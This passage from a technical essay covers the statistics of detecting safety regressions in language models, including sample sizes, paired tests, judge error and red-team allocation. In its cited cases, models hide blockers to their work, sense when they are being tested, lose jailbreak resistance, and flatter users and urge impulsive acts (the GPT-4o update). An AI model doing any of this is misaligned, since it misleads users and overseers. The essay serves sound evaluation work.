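In these calculations, a "run" means a new random set of prompts. Repeating the test with the same 440 prompts would often put the same category last, because it would still contain the hard prompts it happened to get the first time. The second test therefore adds hardly any information about the category as a whole, even though it can look like confirmation.

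Chance can also make a useless repair look successful. Suppose a developer adds training examples for the worst category and tests the new model on fresh prompts. If the category scored low only by chance, its score will probably rise towards 90% even if the new examples did nothing.

Training adds another source of variation that the binomial calculation leaves out. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same harmless dataset with five training seeds. After four passes through the data, the share of all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts that the model complied with ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed and on random sampling of the model's words. They also found that repeated tests of a single model varied more after fine-tuning than before.

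### Larger slices, intervals, pooling and fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to write more prompts. The table shows how the results for the same imaginary model, with a true refusal rate of 90% in all 44 categories, change as each category gets more prompts.

| Prompts per category | Typical worst score (median) | Chance that the worst score is 70% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 96% |
| 20 | 75% | 39% |
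| 50 | 80% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 83% | Below 0.1% |

Even with 4,400 prompts in total, the worst category typically looks seven points worse than it is, though that error is no longer large enough to look like a collapse. Rewording existing prompts is an easy way to enlarge a category, but ten requests in twenty wordings each provide less information than 200 separate requests, because a model that lacks information about one particular poison may fail on all twenty wordings of a request about it.

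Developers can also report a confidence interval for each slice, which is a range of true refusal rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 7 refusals out of 10, an exact 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%, so the true rate could still be 90%. For 70 out of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%, which is good evidence of a problem. Intervals are just as important for reassuring results, since a perfect score on ten prompts is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. With 44 intervals, a few will miss the true rate by chance, so a developer who searches them for failures also needs to correct for the number of slices.

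A hierarchical model reduces noise by assuming that slices have something in common. It pulls each score towards the average, and pulls small slices harder than large ones. In a simple version, for a slice with k correct answers out of n:

pooled estimate = (k + m × μ) / (n + m)

Here μ is the average over all slices, and m, which is estimated from the data, controls how strongly that average counts. If all 44 categories had a true refusal rate of 90%, their scores on ten prompts each would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the observed spread is no larger than that, there is no sign of real differences between categories, and m should be very large. A spread of about 11.3 points would give an m of 20. With that m, a category with 7 refusals out of 10 would have a pooled estimate of 83%, and one with 70 out of 100 would have 73%.

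Pooling works well when the slices differ modestly, but losing a rare behavior may severely affect one slice and leave the rest unchanged. In the opening example, a pruned-data model refused 10 of 20 self-harm prompts and 95% of everything else. With an m of 20, the pooled estimate for that slice is about 73%, so a developer might dismiss a collapse as a mild weakness. A more elaborate model could pool only related slices, so that the estimate for self-harm prompts in Spanish also used results from self-harm prompts in English. Developers should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, whichever pooling model they use.

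Retesting the suspicious slice with new prompts avoids that assumption. The developer runs all 44 categories, picks the worst, writes 100 new prompts for it and scores it on those alone, because the category came last partly through bad luck on its original ten. The chance of 80 or fewer refusals is about 0.2% if the true refusal rate is 90%, and about 99% if it is 70%. The two rounds take 540 prompts, instead of the 4,400 needed to test every category with 100. The retest won't catch a weak category that got a lucky score in the first round, so behaviors with serious consequences should have large slices from the start.

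A tool such as CoEval can generate the new prompts, and both models should answer the same set. CoEval's method of combining scores is less suitable because it gives more weight to questions on which models' scores differ and less to judges that disagree with the rest. This helps rank models, but a release limit requires an estimate of how often the model fails, and a judge that disagrees with the others may be the only one to detect an unusual failure.

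### Rewording a prompt and requiring the same decision

A model trained on a pruned set can still behave safely on ordinary prompts but fail when a prompt contains a spelling mistake or unusual wording. Software engineers use metamorphic testing to find this kind of fault. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the output matches that expectation. For instance, a typing error in a film review should not change whether a classifier labels it as positive.

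*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) turns this into a regression test for successive versions of a text classifier. The tool makes a fixed set of original and altered inputs and runs both versions on it. It keeps only the originals that both versions classify correctly, then compares how often each version handles the altered inputs as it should. It flags a regression if the newer version's pass rate is lower than the older version's by more than a set threshold. The developer decides which kinds of regression block a release and which only produce a warning.

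Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a BERT classifier. They started with a base version, retrained it, distilled it, and then quantized it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. They altered datasets for judging sentiment, logical relations between sentences, and news topics in ten ways. Of 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 as regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation led to the most flags and quantization to only one, so distillation must account for at least eight of the 16.

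All the flagged regressions involved superficial changes such as extra spaces, capital letters and typing errors. In one case, retraining raised accuracy on ordinary inputs from 46.5% to 72.6%. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%.

None of this tested safety, and Hossain and colleagues don't report repeating it with different training seeds, but the method would suit comparing models trained on the full and pruned data. If a person writes that a friend has swallowed a whole packet of painkillers, the model should urge them to get emergency help. It should do the same if the message is full of typos, is in Spanish, or comes after ten messages about homework. Other changes should alter the model's decision. If the friend took one tablet, as directed on the label, there is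 no emergency, and a model that still tells the user to call an ambulance is reacting to the word "painkillers". The matched harmless prompts can provide these cases.

Applying the method to language models takes extra work. A language model writes an answer instead of returning a label as a classifier does, so a judge has to decide whether two answers amount to the same decision. Each version of a prompt also needs several answers, and an alteration can accidentally change the prompt's meaning. Alteron checks that a simulated typing error doesn't produce another real word, and it logs rejected alterations. Translations and fictional settings are harder to check automatically.

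The comparison also excludes the most obvious losses. If the pruned-data model no longer recognizes the painkiller message as an emergency even in its original wording, the two models disagree on the original, so the prompt drops out of the matched set and doesn't count as a regression. A developer therefore needs the ordinary slice scores as well.

Small losses can also accumulate when, as with Alteron, each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next. If the threshold is five points and four updates each lose four points, every update passes but the model ends up 16 points worse. A developer who prunes data in several rounds should keep the original full-data model as a permanent baseline.

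### GPT-6.2 and a stable overall result

A model can get worse at specific behaviors even when its overall results are stable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user might then believe that a task was complete when it wasn't.

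OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The change in this behavior was visible because OpenAI tested for it specifically. A single alignment score could have concealed it, since most results were stable and some improved. The example is not evidence about data pruning, because successive model generations can differ in many ways besides the choice of training examples.

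OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced the omissions. A slice score therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a developer should test the model alone and also the product as people will use it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, also notes that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests in response. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so reads similar scores as a sign that safety is getting worse.

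In any list of named groups, prompts written to test one behavior can be easy for a model to recognize as tests, and it may then behave differently than it would in real use. Comparing the full-data and pruned-data models reduces this problem if both recognize tests about equally often. A release limit on one model's score doesn't involve that comparison, so its prompts need to resemble real conversations as closely as possible.

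## How many tests a comparison needs

Finding out whether a pruned-data model fails more often than the full-data model usually takes many more prompts than estimating how high the pruned-data model's failure rate could be. A test that finds few or no failures can therefore be large enough to put an upper limit on that rate but much too small to tell the two models apart.

### What a clean result shows

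A clean result is a test run in which no failure was observed. Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of some kind, and a developer tests it on n of them, picked at random. The model passes each prompt with probability 1 − p, so:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | 20 prompts | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 8% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
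| 0.1% | 98% | 78% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 95% | 81% |

A model that fails on one prompt in 100 would almost always fail at least once on AdvBench's 520 prompts, but a model that fails on one in 1,000 would pass all of them more often than not.

To find what a clean result rules out, set the chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. With 95% confidence, a model with no failures in n trials has a failure rate below about 3/n. For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, and for a slice of 20 it is 14%. (A two-sided interval uses 3.7 instead of 3, which is why the limits for ten prompts in the previous section were wider.)

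The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Requiring zero failures often rejects models whose true failure rate is acceptable. Zero failures in 299 prompts shows that the rate is below 1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would get that result only 22% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the developer could accept up to four failures and still put the limit below 1%, and the model with a rate of 0.1% would pass almost every time.

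The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Finding no failures on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence about how often a model fails in ordinary conversation.

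### Telling two models apart

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% and use the standard error to calculate how many prompts they need.

If two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂ and each answers n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A one-sided 5% test reports a loss when the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the models are equally good. To cross that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it, or 2.486 in all. Solving for n gives:

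n = 2.486² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, that is 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,680 prompts per model.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 5% | About 10 |
| 10% and 5% | 340 |
| 3% and 1% | 600 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,680 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 18,500 |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as ten, but it shows why a slice of 20 prompts was enough to reveal the collapse in the self-harm example at the start. A slice that size would almost certainly miss a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.

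In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note that common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, which they consider too few for reliable comparisons. They also give the case for small datasets, which make research affordable and can still show large effects. The table supports both views because the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the loss.

Low power also makes the losses a test finds look larger than they are. Suppose the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, and each model answers 520 prompts. The standard error is 0.53 points, so an observed difference must be about 0.9 points or more to count as significant. Every significant loss therefore looks at least about 1.8 times its true size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns language researchers about this exaggeration and advises against calculating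 power afterwards from the observed difference, because that difference is noisy. A developer should choose the smallest loss worth detecting before the test and calculate the sample size from that.

### What existing benchmarks can support

Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. The formula above gives similar results.

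| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% |

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed failure rates, and don't measure the quality of a suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's harmless prompts test over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. For a more common failure, with a rate of 8%, half of the suites had at least 80% power.

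Kaur argues that a clean result on a benchmark can be valuable even when the benchmark is too small for a comparison, and calculates how many clean prompts different claims need. In the table, "evidence of 10 to 1" means that a model with half the stated failure rate is ten times as likely to produce a clean result as a model with the stated rate.

| Claim after a clean result | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
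|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of 2 to 1 for the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Evidence of 10 to 1 for the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Evidence of 100 to 1 for the lower rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The second row comes from the formula for a clean result. The other rows come from the ratio of two such formulas, [(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n, and recalculating them gives the same numbers. AdvBench is large enough for the first three claims at a rate of 1% and for none of them at 0.1%. The largest suite is large enough for all four at 1% but only the first at 0.1%.

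The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, Kaur's rule requires evidence of 100 to 1. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that takes more than 92,000 independent prompts. Kaur concludes that such cases need other kinds of evidence, and extends the calculation to red-team campaigns, in which people or programs search for failures. Some statistical methods can estimate the probability of rare outputs from fewer samples.

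### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The sample sizes for comparisons assume that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for both. Suppose the two models answer 300 shared prompts with these results:

| | Full-data model safe | Full-data model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned-data model safe | 249 | 1 |
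| Pruned-data model fails | 10 | 40 |

The full-data model fails on 41 prompts (13.7%) and the pruned-data model on 50 (16.7%). If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, and a difference of at least 3 points would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

McNemar's test uses only the 11 prompts on which the models disagree. If pruning made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of getting at least 10 heads in 11 tosses is:

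(11 + 1) / 2^11 = 12 / 2,048 = 0.006

This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing was lost. It is 0.012 if the developer also counts results equally extreme in the other direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the one-sided version for checking whether a modified model has got worse. With more than 20,000 shared questions, the researchers could detect an accuracy drop of only 0.3 points.

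Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows where the gain comes from:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual prompts. Here r is 0.86, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.9 points to 1.1. Miller expects some reduction even for unrelated models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

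Pairing can help only to a limited extent when failures are rare. In the best case, the pruned-data model fails wherever the full-data model does and on some other prompts too, so every disagreement goes the same way. Four such disagreements give a p-value of 1/16, which is too high, and five give 1/32, which is low enough. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five, a test must produce 6.7 on average. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate then takes about 340 shared prompts, compared with 600 per model without pairing. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 1,340, compared with 3,680.

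A loss shows up as more scores flipping from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Flips alone aren't evidence of a loss. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified model or changed only the software or hardware it ran on, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores flipped, because tiny rounding differences can change an answer.

Prompts on which both models always agree lengthen this test without adding information, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores are unlikely to flip. They identified these questions by running the original model ten times with some randomness. Removing them nearly halved a large benchmark and kept 86% of the flips that one form of compression caused. This could backfire when testing for a lost behavior, because it would remove prompts that the full-data model handles safely every time, and the pruned-data model may now fail on those prompts.

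### Correcting for 44 slices

A p-value of 0.006 for one slice is good evidence if the developer planned to test only that slice, but much weaker evidence if the slice is the worst of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. Even if pruning changed nothing, the chance that at least one of 44 slices would give a result this extreme could be as high as 1 − 0.994^44, or about 23%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0011 for 44 slices. The result of 10 to 1 no longer passes, but 10 to 0 would, with a p-value of 1/1,024. Holm's correction is less strict overall. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/44, the next with 0.05/43 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the 10 to 1 result had the smallest p-value of the 44, it would still fail, because Holm's first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

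Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine many tests into one verdict:

- The pooled test adds up the disagreements from all slices and treats them as one large test. It works best when the loss is spread across many slices.
- The max drop test finds the slice with the most lopsided disagreements, then simulates coin tosses for all the slices to see how often chance alone would make the worst one look as bad.
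- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the slices and is a compromise between the other two.

The max drop test suits the loss of a rare behavior because the loss may affect only one slice. Suppose the other 43 slices contain 200 unrelated disagreements, 100 in each direction. Pooling them with the affected slice's 10-to-1 split gives 110 to 101, with a p-value of about 0.29, so the pooled test misses the loss.

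Planning can also make the correction less strict. If the developer names five critical slices before the test, the threshold for each is 0.01, and a 10-to-1 result meets it. The developer can still use results from the other slices to find possible losses and check them with new prompts.

### Why related prompts count for less

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, which several wordings or translations of one request are not. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

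effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 300 prompts consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, they are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts when ρ is 0.1 and about 55 when ρ is 0.5. If the prompts within each family always pass or fail together, the 300 are equivalent to 30.

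Miller's clustered standard error measures the effect directly from the results. For a paired comparison, the calculation starts by giving each prompt a score of 1 if only the pruned-data model fails, −1 if only the full-data model fails, and 0 otherwise. It then goes through these steps:

1. Subtract the average score from each prompt's score.
2. Add up the results within each family and square each family's total.
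3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

Suppose the ten new failures in the example are ten wordings of one request, and the single failure in the other direction belongs to another family. The standard error then rises from 1.1 points to 3.3, which is larger than the 3-point difference. The p-value of 0.006 is wrong in this case because the calculation counted one lost answer ten times. Miller found that clustered standard errors on real benchmarks could be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.9 for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages.

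Researchers can also account for families of related prompts by resampling. To calculate its confidence intervals, *How I Aligned Your Model* resamples whole families 2,000 times, keeping every translation and variant of a request together, and recalculates the score each time. The intervals for averages over many languages were about 1.5 to 4 points wide. Those for English alone, which rest on at most 200 original requests, were wide.

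### Showing that no important loss occurred

A small test can miss a real loss, so a developer can't conclude from a non-significant difference that nothing was lost. If two models agree on all 20 prompts in a slice, the pruned-data model could still fail on up to 14% of similar prompts that the full-data model handles safely (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out an increase in the failure rate larger than a set margin. The developer fixes the margin before the test, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the increase. If the top of the interval is below the margin, the pruned-data model passes. Because only the top of the interval matters, this is a one-sided 5% test. The table uses 300 shared prompts, a margin of 3 percentage points and an approximate interval.

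| New failures / failures that disappeared | Increase in failure rate, 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 | −0.9 to 1.6 points | Any loss is below the margin |
| 5 / 0 | 0.5 to 2.9 points | There is a loss, but it is below the margin |
| 10 / 1 | 1.2 to 4.8 points | There is a loss, and it may exceed the margin |
| 14 / 10 | −1.4 to 4.0 points | The test is inconclusive |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either the first or the last row, although only the first row shows that the loss is small.

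Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none stated a margin in advance. Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons and found that the typical share of questions on which the models differed was about five times the typical difference in overall accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

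The number of shared prompts a non-inferiority test needs depends on d, the share of prompts on which the models disagree, and on the margin:

n = 2.486² × d / margin²

If the models disagree on 4% of prompts, a margin of 3 points takes about 275 prompts, 2 points takes 620 and 1 point takes 2,500. Singh presents this formula for a test that rules out both a loss and an improvement beyond the margin, but it gives that test only about 60% power. It gives 80% power for a test that rules out only a loss, which is enough here because it isn't a problem if the model trained on pruned data is safer. The formula also assumes that the true loss is zero, so a model with a small real loss needs more prompts. The two models will probably disagree more often after data pruning than after compression, because they come from separate training runs.

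Requiring every slice to pass takes even more prompts. If each of 44 slices has 80% power, a model that lost nothing would pass them all only about once in 20,000 attempts. For an 80% chance of passing all 44, each slice needs 99.5% power and nearly three times as many prompts. The developer doesn't need to lower the 5% threshold in this case, because adding slices only makes it harder for a model to pass them all.

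*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) used several of these methods to test whether a time-saving change weakened models' refusals. The models send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the change was to use fewer experts. The models answered the same 472 harmful prompts before and after the change. The researchers used exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction for 21 comparisons and a margin of 3 points. To measure noise, they also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, and the net change never exceeded 2.75 points in 84 comparisons.

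One model's rate of harmful answers to a jailbreak rose by 18.4 points, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points for all the affected models. The researchers then settled on an analysis before testing a repair on 889 new prompts. Three repaired models were 0.6 to 2.6 points worse than the originals. All three increases were below the margin, but only two models passed, because the test also has to allow for chance.

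A model can fail a non-inferiority test without being worse. For example, *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes six versions of an experiment on the same 15 tasks. Four failed to show non-inferiority only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper treats as a sign of too little data.

A margin, like a release limit, proves little if it is chosen after the test. *PRISM* (2026) reports an analysis using a 7-point margin suggested by a reviewer, but labels the analysis exploratory because the data had already been seen.

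The margin also has to suit the original failure rate, since a 3-point margin would let a 1% rate almost quadruple. For severe harms, a developer could instead limit the new rate to a multiple of the original, such as twice, but the test would then need far more prompts.

### One answer per prompt is a noisy measurement

So far we have assumed that each prompt has one fixed result, but a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

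For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three responses and 97.8% for ten. Agreement also depended on the temperature. A single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time when the model always picked the most likely word, but only 90.3% of the time at the highest temperature.

A majority verdict can also mislead about safety, because a model that gives a dangerous answer in four attempts out of ten still counts as safe. It is better to record how often each of the two models fails on each prompt and compare those rates.

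Repeated answers to one prompt are related, so a developer should average them before calculating the standard error. Otherwise, ten answers to one prompt would count as ten prompts. Kaur found a similar ambiguity in the safety report for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a failure rate per prompt of 1.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't show how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

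Miller separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variation between prompts + variation between answers / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of answers per prompt, reduces only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the developer can collect only a fixed number of responses, getting one answer to each of many prompts gives the lowest variance. Repeated answers are most useful when good prompts are scarce, as they often are for rare behaviors.

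Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but can also change how often the model fails. Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise, and Beyer and colleagues note that users normally receive randomly sampled answers. A developer should test at the temperature users will get. Repeated sampling from one model doesn't measure the variation between training runs. Measuring that requires training more models.

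### How judge errors hide a change

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 5 are real failures. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. On average, it flags 4.5 real failures and 19.9 safe responses, or about 24 in total. If real failures double to 10, the judge flags an average of 9 real failures and 19.8 safe responses, or about 29 in total.

| | 5 real failures | 10 real failures |
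|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Safe responses flagged | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Total flagged | 24.4 | 28.8 |

The true failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, but the measured rate has risen only from 2.4% to 2.9%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 16,500 responses per model, compared with 3,680 with a perfect judge.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct the estimate:

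true failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With 24.4 flags, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%. The correction removes the bias, but the standard error is still about 0.55 percentage points. The corrected estimate is also very sensitive to errors in the assumed rates. If the judge flags 1.5% of safe responses instead of 2%, the developer would see about 19 flags and calculate a failure rate below zero.

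*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It combines a small set of human-labeled responses with a much larger set labeled only by the judge, and uses the human labels to keep the estimated error rates within a plausible range. The method reduced the average squared error by up to 9%, or by up to 30% in a version that let the judge's accuracy vary with its confidence. Rare failures remain difficult because, at a failure rate of 0.5%, 500 randomly chosen responses would contain only two or three failures, too few to show how many the judge misses.

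People could instead read all 24 flagged responses, which takes little work and removes most false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find. If people also check 100 of the 976 unflagged responses and find no failures, there could still be up to about 29 among the rest, by the rule of three. It is better to measure misses by giving the judge known failures, ideally including examples of the specific behavior that might be lost.

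False alarms also build up with repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and a developer collects 50 safe responses to one prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the errors are independent. If a single flagged response counted as failing the prompt, a safe model would then fail most prompts.

A judge can also make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the failure rates the two judges reported varied by up to 24% across models, even though all the models derived from the same one. If data pruning makes refusals shorter or changes their wording, the judge may report a loss or an improvement that comes only from the change in style. Using more prompts would not remove this error and would make the false result look more convincing.

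The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning and gave them to models that judge the actions of AI agents. The new wording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation. Larsen found that even with fixed instructions, one judge gave mixed verdicts on sets of five identical responses for 9 of 154 prompts. The developer should therefore use the same judge and instructions for both models, and run the judge more than once on some responses to measure how much its verdicts vary.

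Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand whenever researchers test a new attack or defense. For a paired comparison, it is most useful to check the responses on which the judge gave the two models different verdicts, because McNemar's test uses only those. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for two models under the jailbreak, with two annotators who didn't know which version had written each response. The annotators agreed on 97.3% of labels. With their labels, the largest increase in harmful answers fell from 18.4 points to 13.6, so the loss was real but smaller than the automated judge's verdicts had indicated.

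## Red-teaming by category and searching for unlisted losses

Adding prompts to a benchmark makes its results more precise, but only for the behaviors those prompts cover. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations can detect only what their designers set out to measure. On this view, testers should also search for failures, using the model's answers to decide where to look next.

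Testers can search for lost behaviors by working through a list of categories, reserving some effort for each, or by looking through the model's answers for patterns that nobody has named. If either search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been poor.

### A fault that no release test tracked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

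OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of the model had generally looked good in tests on fixed sets of prompts and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

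OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model more sycophantic. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Data pruning did not cause this failure, but for a tester it is much like a behavior lost through pruning, because the model got worse in a way that the usual scores didn't show.

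The case supports open-ended testing, since people noticed something that the fixed tests missed. It also supports a longer list of behaviors to test for. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, because its published guidelines already discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The testers' warnings were hard to act on, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

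OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over such warnings even when the numbers look good. A developer comparing models trained on the pruned and full datasets could turn each vague complaint into a new slice by writing prompts that might bring out the problem and running them on both models.

### Dividing the effort between slices

In red-teaming, a group of testers tries to make a model fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adaptability as a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks, since testers can design prompts for the particular model they are testing. It also warns that testers may miss important kinds of risk, and that results can depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make.

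Testers who choose their own targets may spend most of their time on whatever succeeds quickly. Stratified red-teaming avoids this by assigning effort to every slice in advance. There are three common ways to divide it:

- Equal allocation gives every slice the same number of prompts.
- Proportional allocation follows each slice's share of real use.
- Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more prompts to slices that are large or have variable results.

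Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the formulas behind the third rule. If W is a slice's share of use and S is the standard deviation of results within it, then:

prompts for a slice = total prompts × (W × S) / (sum of W × S over all slices)

standard error of the average = √(sum of W² × S² / n over all slices)

Here n is the number of prompts in each slice. The second formula assumes that each slice has many more possible prompts than the developer tests. For a failure rate p, S is the square root of p(1 − p). S is largest when a model fails half the time and close to zero when it almost always passes.

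In this example with invented figures, a developer has 600 prompts to divide among three slices and takes the expected failure rates from tests of the full-data model.

| Slice | Share of use | Expected failure rate | Equal | Proportional | Neyman | Neyman, at least 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 78% | 1% | 200 | 468 | 272 | 229 |
| Harmful requests framed as fiction | 20% | 30% | 200 | 120 | 321 | 271 |
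| Messages from people in crisis | 2% | 1% | 200 | 12 | 7 | 100 |
| Standard error of the average, in points | | | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise average, but it assigns only seven prompts to the crisis slice. If pruning has raised the failure rate there from 1% to 10%, the developer would still see no failures 48% of the time. That chance falls to 28% with the 12 prompts of proportional allocation, and to well below 0.1% with 100 prompts.

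The minimum of 100 makes the average only slightly less precise, and about 87 extra prompts would make up for it, so the minimum is worthwhile when the worst group matters.

When developers use Neyman allocation to search for lost behaviors, they have to guess how variable each slice is, and the obvious source for that guess is the full-data model's results. This can lead them to test too little on slices that the full-data model handled almost perfectly, even though pruning can only remove behaviors that model had.

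A small trial run on the pruned-data model doesn't solve the problem. If the first five crisis prompts all pass, the estimated variation is zero, and a simple rule may never return to the slice. Morikawa and colleagues found that simple rules of this kind could do more than ten times worse when the trial samples were small. Their own method chooses one prompt at a time. Before each choice, it draws a plausible value of S for every slice, from a wider range if it has tested the slice only a little. It then picks the slice in which one more prompt would reduce the error most, using this formula:

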